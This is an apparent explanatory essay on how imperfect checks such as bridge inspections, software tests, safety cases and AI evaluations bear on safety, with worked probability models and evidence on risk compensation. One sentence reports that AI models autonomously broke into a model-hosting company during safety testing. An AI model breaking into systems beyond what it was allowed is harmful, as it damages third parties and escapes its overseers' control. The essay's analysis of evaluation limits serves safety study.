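# How reliance on fallible verification methods affects safety in engineering and AI

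## What a check can show, and how trust in it can affect safety

Engineers, software developers and AI companies check a system to decide whether it is safe enough to use. A check is any test, inspection, calculation, proof, review or monitor used to make this decision. Verification is checking a system against stated requirements. Assurance is justified confidence that the system is safe, and also the work of producing that confidence. Almost every check misses some faults, so the safety of a bridge, an airliner or an AI model depends on more than how many faults its checks find. It also depends on whether people keep looking for faults after the system passes, and whether the pass leads them to use it more boldly.

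### Checks on bridges, aircraft, software and AI models

Inspectors usually check road bridges by eye. The United States has had National Bridge Inspection Standards since 1971, and according to the Federal Highway Administration, visual inspection is the primary tool for the inspections they require. For a close inspection, the inspector rides a man-lift up to the girders and searches the welds and rivet holes for fatigue cracks, which grow as traffic loads and unloads the steel.

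Aircraft go through a longer series of checks. For example, a manufacturer tests how well a propeller withstands a bird strike, and maintenance crews later search the metal for cracks using eddy currents, small electric currents that a crack disturbs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the bird-strike test in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* to show how little one check can establish. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the engineering decisions its manufacturer made throughout development, and that the absence of a crash during testing would be a poor substitute for those decisions.

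Software developers run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with what it should be. They can also read each other's code, analyse it with a tool that does not execute it, or prove theorems about what the program does. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2014) list all these methods and add that none of them, including proof, can guarantee quality on its own. They quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth's 1977 warning about a piece of his code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." A proof covers the program as the prover has described it, and the description may be wrong.

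The usual check on an AI model is an AI evaluation, a test of what the model can do or tends to do. The results inform decisions about its training, release or safeguards. One form is red teaming, which Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes as a manual investigation of the limits of a model's capabilities. A red-teamer might spend days trying to get a model to produce working attack code. If the model cannot do it, the developer has a reason to call the model safe in that respect. Transformer also reported that evaluation researchers expected developers would soon lose this reason, because models would become able to take dangerous actions.

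### Misses, false alarms and the meaning of a pass

A check can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a dangerous fault, which statisticians call a false negative, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a fault that does not exist. A check's detection probability is the chance that it finds a given kind of fault when that fault is present.

How often a check finds a flaw depends on the kind of flaw, as an experiment on bridge inspection shows. For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) built a full-height mock-up of a steel bridge with cracks in known places and asked 30 working inspectors to find them. On average, each inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks in the painted part, or 65%, and made 90 false calls. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks. Longer cracks were generally easier to find: the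 detection rate was 46% for cracks of half an inch to an inch and 91% for those of more than five inches. But 23 of the 30 inspectors found the smallest crack, a half-inch cut at a rivet hole, while all 30 missed a 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld.

Thirty inspectors looked at that weld and none reported the crack. Thirty clean reports would look like overwhelming evidence of a sound weld to anyone who did not know the crack was there. But "no fault found" describes only what the inspectors did and saw. To conclude that the steel has no fault, one needs to know how likely the inspectors were to find such a crack.

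The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he overstated this on purpose and discussed exceptions himself. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try every one, and passing them all proves the function correct. Few systems of any size allow this, and AI models do not, because people can give them practically any input. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. The test tasks only approximate real ones, and users with more freedom than the testers may get considerably more out of the same model.

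Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on what a pass is worth. Suppose that one system in ten is faulty, that the check passes every sound system, and that it catches 80% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 systems 900 are sound, and all of these pass. Of the 100 faulty systems the check catches 80 and lets 20 through. So 920 systems pass, 20 of them faulty, and a system that has passed is still faulty with a probability of 20/920, or about 2.2%. If the check catches only half of the faulty systems, 950 pass, 50 of them faulty, and the probability is about 5.3%. In general, with *p* for the share of systems that are faulty beforehand and *d* for the detection probability,

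P(faulty, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The risk that remains after a pass depends on both how many systems were faulty to begin with and how many faults the check catches. If half of all systems were faulty to begin with, a system that passed the 80% check would still have about a 17% chance of being faulty, so a certified system from a careless factory is much more likely to be faulty than one from a careful factory. Both figures are usually estimates. Someone who believes a check catches 80% of faults when it catches 50% will underestimate the remaining risk by more than half, and they can't discover the mistake from the pass itself.

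False alarms hardly change this result. If the check also rejects one sound system in ten, 830 systems pass, of which 20, or 2.4%, are faulty. But a rejection no longer shows that a system is faulty, because 90 of the 170 rejected systems are sound. Campbell and colleagues counted false alarms because each suspected crack takes time and may require a more expensive test.

A second check would reduce the remaining risk further if it can find faults that the first one misses. Dependent checks add less than they seem to because they tend to miss the same faults. The thirty inspectors at the weld are an extreme case. A system's residual uncertainty is whatever remains unknown about its safety after it has passed every check. The 2.2% in the example is only the part we can calculate when *p* and *d* are known.

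### The safety case

No single check can show that a system is safe, so someone has to explain why the checks together are enough. In several industries the developer does this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

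In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is a probability of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That is far too rare for any test campaign to observe directly. The evidence includes evaluation results and a report from outside red-teamers. To support such a strong claim with a few weeks of testing, the developer has to reason about what the tests would have caught, and a safety case requires the developer to write that reasoning down where others can challenge it.

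Whether this works in practice is less certain. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. They also acknowledge critics' charge that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that serve only to approve a conclusion already reached. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could become like this. In much of the AI literature, they say, the argument is that a model is safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment, with little about the earlier decisions that shaped it. If they are right, developers can write a safety case and still mistake "no fault found" for "no fault present".

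### Direct and indirect effects

A check affects safety directly when it finds a fault and someone then repairs or withdraws the system. This usually improves safety, but a test can occasionally cause harm itself. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

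The indirect effect occurs when designers, operators and managers act differently because they know that the check exists or that the system has passed it. Two important kinds of change, complacency and risk compensation, are easy to confuse. Complacency means checking less, or less carefully, because one trusts something or someone else to catch the faults. A bridge inspector who hurries past the welds because he expects an ultrasonic team the following week is complacent. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. An owner who raises the weight limit because the bridge has just passed its inspection is compensating, even if the inspection was excellent. In the formula, complacency among inspectors lowers *d* and complacency among designers raises *p*. The higher weight limit makes any crack that the inspection missed more dangerous.

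Automation bias, a form of over-trust closely related to complacency, occurs when people follow an automated aid's output, or its lack of an alert, despite other available evidence. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias and complacency overlap and that attention is central to both. It also reported that both occur in experts as well as novices.

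Complacency and risk compensation can occur together. Bjørnskau and Fosser (1996) measured drivers' speed and attention on a Norwegian main road before and after the authorities installed lighting, and used an unlit section of the same road for comparison. Under the lights, drivers went a little faster, which is risk compensation, and paid less attention, which resembles complacency. Yet earlier research had shown that road lighting reduces accidents in darkness. The indirect effects of a safety measure may therefore offset only part of its direct benefit.

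The road-safety chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) expresses the actual safety change as (1 + *f*) times the engineering change, which is the change expected if nobody altered their behaviour. If *f* is zero, people have not reacted in a way that affects safety. If it is between −1 and 0, their reaction has cancelled part of the gain, and if it is below −1, the measure does harm. The same formula applies to the check in the Bayes example, which cuts the share of faulty systems in service from 10% to 2.2%, a reduction of 78%. If designers came to rely on the check and grew careless, so that 20% of systems were faulty before it instead of 10%, then 4.8% of the systems that passed would be faulty. That is a reduction of only 52% from the original 10%, so *f* is about −0.33. The initial fault rate would have to rise to about 36% before the checked systems were as bad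 as the unchecked ones had been.

These design-office figures are invented, but the road data in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cover almost the whole range. For compulsory seat belts, the chapter puts *f* close to zero and possibly above it, perhaps because fastening the belt reminds people that they could crash. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took curves faster than other drivers but still kept a larger safety margin. Painted pedestrian crossings had the worst result. Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians on marked crossings as on unmarked ones, apparently because the paint made pedestrians more confident without making drivers more careful.

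The chapter avoids the term "risk compensation" because it seems to explain the behaviour as well as describe it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* uses the term only for the observable behaviour and distinguishes it from risk homeostasis, the disputed hypothesis that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk at a preferred level. One can accept that the behaviour occurs without accepting this hypothesis.

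Tyres and street lights, however, are protections, not checks. They keep working when the driver speeds up, whereas passing an inspection does not change the bridge. The case for applying results about protections to AI checks is so far mostly argument. *Improving the safety of AI evals* suggests that people might deploy a certified model with fewer safety measures than an uncertified one, so certification could reduce safety overall, and that companies have a commercial reason to prefer quick and lax evaluations. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) warns more generally that some safety work may lead others to skip precautions they would otherwise take. Both mechanisms are plausible, but that does not establish the size of *f*, or even its sign.

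### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to calculate, under stated assumptions, how much confidence a pass justifies and how much people would have to change their behaviour in response before a check did more harm than good. Showing that people do change their behaviour requires studying them, preferably with random assignment so that the change can be attributed to the check. The setting limits these studies, because the tasks tend to be short and participants who know they are being watched may be more alert than on an ordinary working day.

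Experiments on the checks themselves, such as the bridge experiment, yield detection probabilities because the researchers know where the faults are. They do not measure what an owner does after a clean report. The figures also apply only to the conditions of the test, so a detection probability from a thorough AI evaluation is little help in estimating what a rushed one would catch. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release where they used to get weeks, often through a rate-limited connection that they share with others.

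Design codes record what a profession has learned to allow for, and service records count real failures, with direct and indirect effects already mixed together. The combined effect is what ultimately matters, but it is hard to interpret. Hauer (1988), in *Research on the effect of road safety measures*, reduced all such research to two questions: how safe is something with the measure in place, and how safe would it have been without it? Researchers can only guess at the second. In German insurance data, for example, cars with anti-lock brakes had more crashes than similar cars without them, according to *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, but riskier drivers may have chosen to buy them. A study of Munich taxis avoided this problem by assigning the brakes to drivers at random. It found fewer crashes of some types, more of others and no net change, although the additional crashes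 were less severe than the ones prevented. A similar experiment on airliner inspections is unlikely, because it would mean leaving a random half of the aircraft uninspected.

Accident investigations can trace how a single decision to rely on a passed check led to disaster, including what the people involved believed at the time. Because they start from failures, they cannot show how often people relied on the same kind of check without harm. Incident reports from AI developers have this limitation and another, because the company describing the failure is often the one that built the model, ran the check and decided to rely on it.

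## Theory: how much confidence a passed check justifies

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much confidence a passed check justifies only if we know roughly what share of systems are faulty and what share of faults the check catches. Developers of a new system often know neither. They might run a control program for some months without seeing a failure, then have to estimate how long it will keep working. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that such a record does not justify confidence very far into the future.

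### Long tests without a failure

The best-known requirement of this kind is that a critical system in a civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ (a billion) hours of operation. The rule left out software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable where engineers put numbers on the other risks. The requirement is less strict than it sounds, even though a billion hours is about 114,000 years. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically on at least one of them, and each aircraft has many such systems.

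Suppose that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing is then e^(−λ*t*₀). A tester with no prior knowledge treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure the high rates have become implausible, and Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). At any given rate, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the new density gives

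P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 9% chance of running for another 10,000, and about one chance in a million of running for another billion. A tester would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before concluding that its median remaining life is a billion hours.

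Littlewood and Strigini admitted that assuming a completely ignorant tester is unrealistic. So they asked what a tester would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the tester already gives it a 46% chance before the test, so almost all the confidence comes from that prior belief.

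*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, reached the same limit with classical statistics. In its example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A laboratory testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and one testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. If the program receives only one input a day and the laboratory can test each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would not shorten the wait.

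Computers have since become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but pointed out that other doubts then matter more. The test equipment may have faults, and so may the oracle, which testers use to tell right outputs from wrong ones. They also denied ever setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can afford to collect.

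### Repairs and track records

When a test does produce failures, the developers can repair the faults and continue. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system through this process. After every tenth failure, they used a statistical model to estimate how long the program would run before failing again. Both times in the table are in the same units of running time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
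|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so as testing continues, testers spend more time on faults that matter less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can gain confidence that it hasn't only by running the program again for a long time. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program until the program would meet an aircraft-style requirement. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

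A developer might instead point to the method. Suppose a company has used the same development method for *n* products and all of them turned out to be reliable enough. If we start with no opinion about the method and treat each product as an independent trial, the probability that the next one will also succeed is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After ten successes out of ten, the probability that the eleventh product succeeds is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that it falls short. The company would need 998 successes in a row to reach 99.9%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A good method followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but by their reckoning not dramatically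 more.

Some practising engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the models assume the same chance of success every time the program runs, whereas real programs store information and depend on surroundings that change. They describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would have given it a 99.9% chance of getting through that day. Daniels and Tudor also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each can stand in for running one copy for a million hours, since no copy has run for a second hour.

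These are good reasons to distrust a favourable number from a long test. A long test is worth even less if its assumptions fail, so on this point the critics and Littlewood and Strigini are closer than they seem. The two sides disagree about what to do next. Daniels and Tudor want evidence that the software is safe before it enters service, without a failure rate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini replied to engineers who held this view that nobody can decide which practices give better assurance without asking how often the systems that pass will later have accidents, which is a question about probability.

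### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Since nobody can observe a risk of one in a billion in a test, experts who report one have usually calculated it, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

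P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also gives the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, and the first term adds almost nothing. The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the reported figure. The formula also applies when a report calls the catastrophe impossible. P(X) can then be above zero even though P(X|A) is zero.

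This result is only as reliable as the two numbers the reader supplied. There is some evidence about the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of flawed arguments in safety reports could be lower, because they may get more care than the average paper, or higher, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. There is hardly any evidence about P(X|not A), and the result is very sensitive to it. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is about two in a billion, only twice the reported figure. The formula shows that a reader cannot take a tiny reported risk at face value, but it doesn't supply the right figure.

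Experts overlooked a flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, but correcting it did not reveal a large risk. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider producing "strange matter" capable of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the risk it reported. The flaw was in the wider safety case, which treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such collisions are harmless, even though people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

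Ord and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. They agree that this holds for risks in general, but when a risk is reported as one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The second is that every argument has some chance of being flawed, so no argument can ever show that a risk is small. They reply that adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are flawed, and that the remaining chance of error can be acceptable if it is small enough for the stakes.

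The AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched has the same difficulty. Its objective is a yearly risk below one in ten million. A reader who thinks the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed can accept that figure only if the yearly risk would still be below one in 100,000 with the flaw. The developer therefore needs some reason to think that the model would probably be safe even if the safety case were wrong.

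An independent second argument is also harder to get than it sounds. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the background theory, the model of the particular problem and the calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A colleague who repeated their arithmetic would have confirmed the wrong answer, since the mistake was in the model.

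### Why two checks are worth less than their product

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. Together they miss 4% (20% × 20%) only if the second check also misses 20% of the faults that the first one missed.

In the earlier example, one such check passed 900 sound systems and 20 of the 100 faulty ones, so 2.2% of the systems that passed were faulty. A second check that is independent of the first catches 16 of those 20 and passes the other 4, which lowers the faulty share to 0.44%. A fully dependent second check misses the same 20, so the share stays at 2.2%.

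Real pairs of checks usually lie somewhere in between, even if the people who carry them out never meet. The explanation comes from research on redundant software, in which separate teams write programs for the same task so that one can cover for another's mistakes. Experiments, beginning with one by Knight and Leveson, showed that such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, built probability models that explain why. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the idea behind these models, which is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. If one program fails on a randomly chosen input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

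The same reasoning applies to checks, with hard-to-find faults in place of hard inputs. Suppose that 80 of the 100 faults are easy, and each check misses an easy fault 5% of the time. The other 20 are hard, and each check misses a hard fault 80% of the time. Each check still misses 20% overall. The first check lets through 4 easy faults and 16 hard ones. Because most of these are hard, the second check misses 13 of the 20, or 65%. A third check of the same kind would still leave about 10 faults, whereas three independent checks that each missed 20% would leave fewer than one. The checks are independent for any particular fault, and they are dependent across the whole set only because faults differ in difficulty.

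Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives Littlewood and Miller's general formula for two programs. Put in terms of checks, it is

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average miss rates and θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that each check misses a particular fault. The last term is their covariance, which is positive if the faults that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.09, more than twice the product of 0.04. If two checks find exactly the same faults hard to the same degree, the covariance can never be negative. But a different kind of check may find different faults hard, and then it can be. Suppose the second check misses only 5% of the faults that are hard for the first and 23.75% of the others, which again makes 20% overall. Fewer than 2 faults in 100 now get past both.

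| Checks, each missing 20% of faults | Faulty systems that pass, out of 100 | Faulty share of all systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 | 2.2% |
| Two, fully dependent | 20 | 2.2% |
| Two, same faults hard for both | 13 | 1.4% |
| Two, independent | 4 | 0.44% |
| Two, different faults hard for each | 1.75 | 0.19% |

On this theory, a 31st bridge inspector would probably have missed the same weld crack as the first 30. A second check should therefore be one that is good at finding what the first tends to miss, even if its overall miss rate is no better.

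The covariance is hard to measure when joint failures are rare. Butler and Finelli imagine redundant programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the true rate is once in ten million. A laboratory could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. Its staff would be tempted to conclude that the programs are independent, and would then overrate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Experiments can reveal dependence when joint failures are common, but they can't show independence at the failure rates that matter most in aviation, because the wait for a joint failure would be too long.

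### How far justified prior beliefs can help

If testing adds so little, most of the confidence has to come from somewhere else, and several replies to the 1993 papers try to put it on a sound footing. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start with an expert who can express only one belief, for example 99% confidence that a protection system fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands. They then assume the worst that fits this statement. If the expert is right, the system fails on exactly 5 in 10,000 demands, and if the expert is wrong it fails every time. With *y* for the claimed failure probability and *x* for the doubt, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most

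*x* + *y* − *xy*.

In this example, the result is 0.0105, about 20 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The calculation is Ord and colleagues' formula with the unknown P(X|not A) set to 1. Using a failure probability of one in 1,000 on this basis requires 99.91% confidence that the true value is below one in 10,000, which few experts could defend.

Fifty successful demands lower the bound from 0.0105 to 0.00057. They rule out a system that fails every time, so the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails on about one demand in 50 and has passed by luck. Bishop and colleagues rightly call their method conservative, since further testing can never bring the bound below the expert's original 0.0005 unless the expert states some further belief. The expert could state a confidence in an even lower failure probability, but experts are known to judge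 such extremes badly. The expert could instead assign some probability, however small, to the system having no faults, and a long enough run without failures would then make this the most likely explanation. The method needs test demands that represent real use and an oracle that recognises every failure. The expert's 99% confidence must also be justified, which no formula can ensure.

Littlewood and Rushby make more of the possibility that a system has no dangerous faults. Their work grew out of the assessment in the early 1990s of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that all of this was correct. The secondary one was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer could reasonably argue that its design had no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such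 a system "possibly perfect". Let *p*A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand and *p*B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. They show that, when we know both values, the probability that both systems fail on the same demand is at most

*p*A × *p*B.

The multiplication is valid here because whether the simple backup system is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. A hard demand may cause the complex primary system to fail, but it can't make a perfect backup imperfect. The bound pessimistically assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the primary system does.

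In practice, assessors do not know the two values, and they may be wrong about both for the same reason, such as a requirement that both design teams misread. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* allows for this in an example that sets both probabilities at one in 1,000 and adds a one in 100,000 chance of a common cause that defeats both systems. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000. Ten elevenths of this comes from the common cause, so better figures for either system would barely reduce the total.

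A claim that a simple system has only one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect also needs evidence. A formal proof is good evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often properties that developers had "proved" turned out to be false. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* looks for the missing evidence in the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

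Engineers have long relied on experience of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini list well-tried design methods, simple designs and small changes between versions among the grounds for confidence before a test begins. If each new version changes only a few parts of a trusted predecessor and then builds up a long service record, a product of ordinary reliability may in time become extremely reliable, with evidence to prove it. This assumes that changing one part leaves the others as safe as they were. But strengthening one member of a mechanical structure can shift the load onto another that wasn't designed to carry it, and in some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good. Software developers also can't build in extra strength the way structural engineers can. A beam designed for twice the expected load will usually carry the expected one, but a program can handle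 a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of a particular combination of values.

Designers can also avoid needing any single program to be extremely reliable. At the time of the 1993 paper, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, however well its developers had tested it. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence for the primary system at Sizewell B supported even that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because higher reliability could be claimed for the simpler backup. The regulators accepted this weaker figure based on how the developers had built and analysed the software. Statistical tests under realistic conditions supported it with high confidence, but only after the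 reactor was licensed.

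## Theory: when trust in a check leads to more risk

The figure of one failure in 1,000 demands at Sizewell B is how often the protection fails when the reactor needs it. If operators trusted the protection and ran the reactor harder, the reactor would need it more often, and accidents would become more frequent even though the figure stayed the same. The best-known theories of this kind of response come from road safety.

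### Peltzman and Wilde

The economist Sam Peltzman treated risk as something drivers choose, weighing the time they save by driving faster against the expected harm from extra crashes. According to Econlib, the US government made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other features compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. A belted driver is less likely to be hurt in a crash, so on this view we should expect the driver to go faster. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman called what drivers choose "driving intensity" and assumed that it depends on their wish to earn more and on what they expect to lose in a crash.

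The theory predicts the direction of the response but not its size. Peltzman later recalled, in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his assistant had estimated what the death rate would have been without seat belts, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled the lives saved inside them. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) more cautiously called the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking. The 1977 critique pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths.

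The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. *リスクホメオスタシス説* (Haga, 2018), a Japanese introduction to the theory, describes it as a feedback loop. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the level they accept and act to close the gap, slowing down when the road seems dangerous and overtaking when it seems safe. They make longer-term decisions the same way, such as how often to service the car. The disputed part of the theory is that people who perceive less risk than they accept will deliberately take more.

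The target level of risk can change. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), it depends on what people expect to gain and lose from safe and unsafe behaviour. Wilde (1986) therefore recommended measures that make people want to be safer. Under his theory, a better brake or a better inspection has no lasting effect on the accident rate unless people change their target or don't notice the improvement.

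### A worked model of an overrated check

A simple model, with invented numbers, applies both theories to checks. Suppose that a check catches a share *d* of the faults in a system and that the users believe it catches a share *d′*. They think that only 1 − *d′* of the original risk remains each time they use the system, so they use it more, or push it harder. Their exposure rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *d′*)^*k*, where *k* measures how strongly they respond. The harm they suffer, relative to having no check, is then

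(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d′*)^*k*.

If *k* is zero, nobody reacts. Wilde's theory corresponds to *k* = 1, because exposure then rises until the perceived risk returns to its original level. Peltzman's theory allows any positive value, since *k* is a price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. The table shows the harm for a check that actually catches 90% of faults. A harm of 1 means that users are no safer than without the check.

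| Strength of response, *k* | Users believe it catches 50% | Users believe it catches 90% | Users believe it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 25 |

When the users' belief is accurate, the formula reduces to (1 − *d*)^(1 − *k*), which exceeds 1 only if *k* does. So people who know how good the check is can lose some or all of its benefit, but they end up worse off than without it only if they respond more strongly than Wilde's theory predicts. If they overrate the check, it can make them worse off at a lower *k*. For example, if they believe it is 99% effective, it does more harm than good once *k* exceeds 0.5.

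If two checks each catch the same 90% of faults, using both still catches only 90%. People who treat the checks as independent will expect to catch 99%, and so underestimate the remaining faults tenfold.

The model exaggerates how much users can raise their exposure. With *k* = 1 and a belief of 99%, they would raise it a hundredfold, which few could do. If they could only triple it, the harm would be 0.3 and the check would still be well worth having. But the model is too favourable in assuming that designers stay as careful as before. If they relax and twice as many systems are faulty to begin with, every figure in the table roughly doubles. The size of *k* has to be measured in studies of real people.

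Exposure can also make a failure more severe. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She would fall from four feet without chalk on her hands, but chalk lets her climb to a height from which the fall may kill her. Likewise, a safety measure that postpones an AI system's first failure might let the system become more powerful before it fails. The measure makes the outcome worse if failure is certain and a later failure is more severe. If it also gives the system a good chance of never failing, it may be worth having.

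### When taking more risk is reasonable

Economists don't regard every such response as a mistake. Suppose that *k* = 1 and the users know that the check catches 90% of faults. Each use is then ten times safer, but they use the system ten times as much, so the total harm stays the same. They could have cut the total harm by 90% by keeping their use unchanged, so if they choose more use instead, they presumably value it more. This holds even for *k* = 1.2, where the total harm rises by about 60% but the users get almost sixteen times as much use.

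Companies can reason in the same way. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm limits its use of AI because a cyberattack could do more damage through a system with broad access. When the firm improves its security controls, its best choice is to deploy more AI. The firm uses part of the added safety to have AI do more work, so someone who counted only successful attacks might conclude that the controls had achieved little.

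This defence requires both that beliefs are accurate and that the people who decide to take more risk bear the harm themselves. Suppose that seat belts halve a driver's risk, that drivers know this, and that *k* is 0.5. Harm to drivers then falls to 0.71 times its earlier level. The belts don't protect pedestrians, so *d* is zero for them and the harm they suffer rises to 1.41 times its earlier level. Pedestrians are worse off for any positive *k*, even if drivers know exactly how much their belts protect them.

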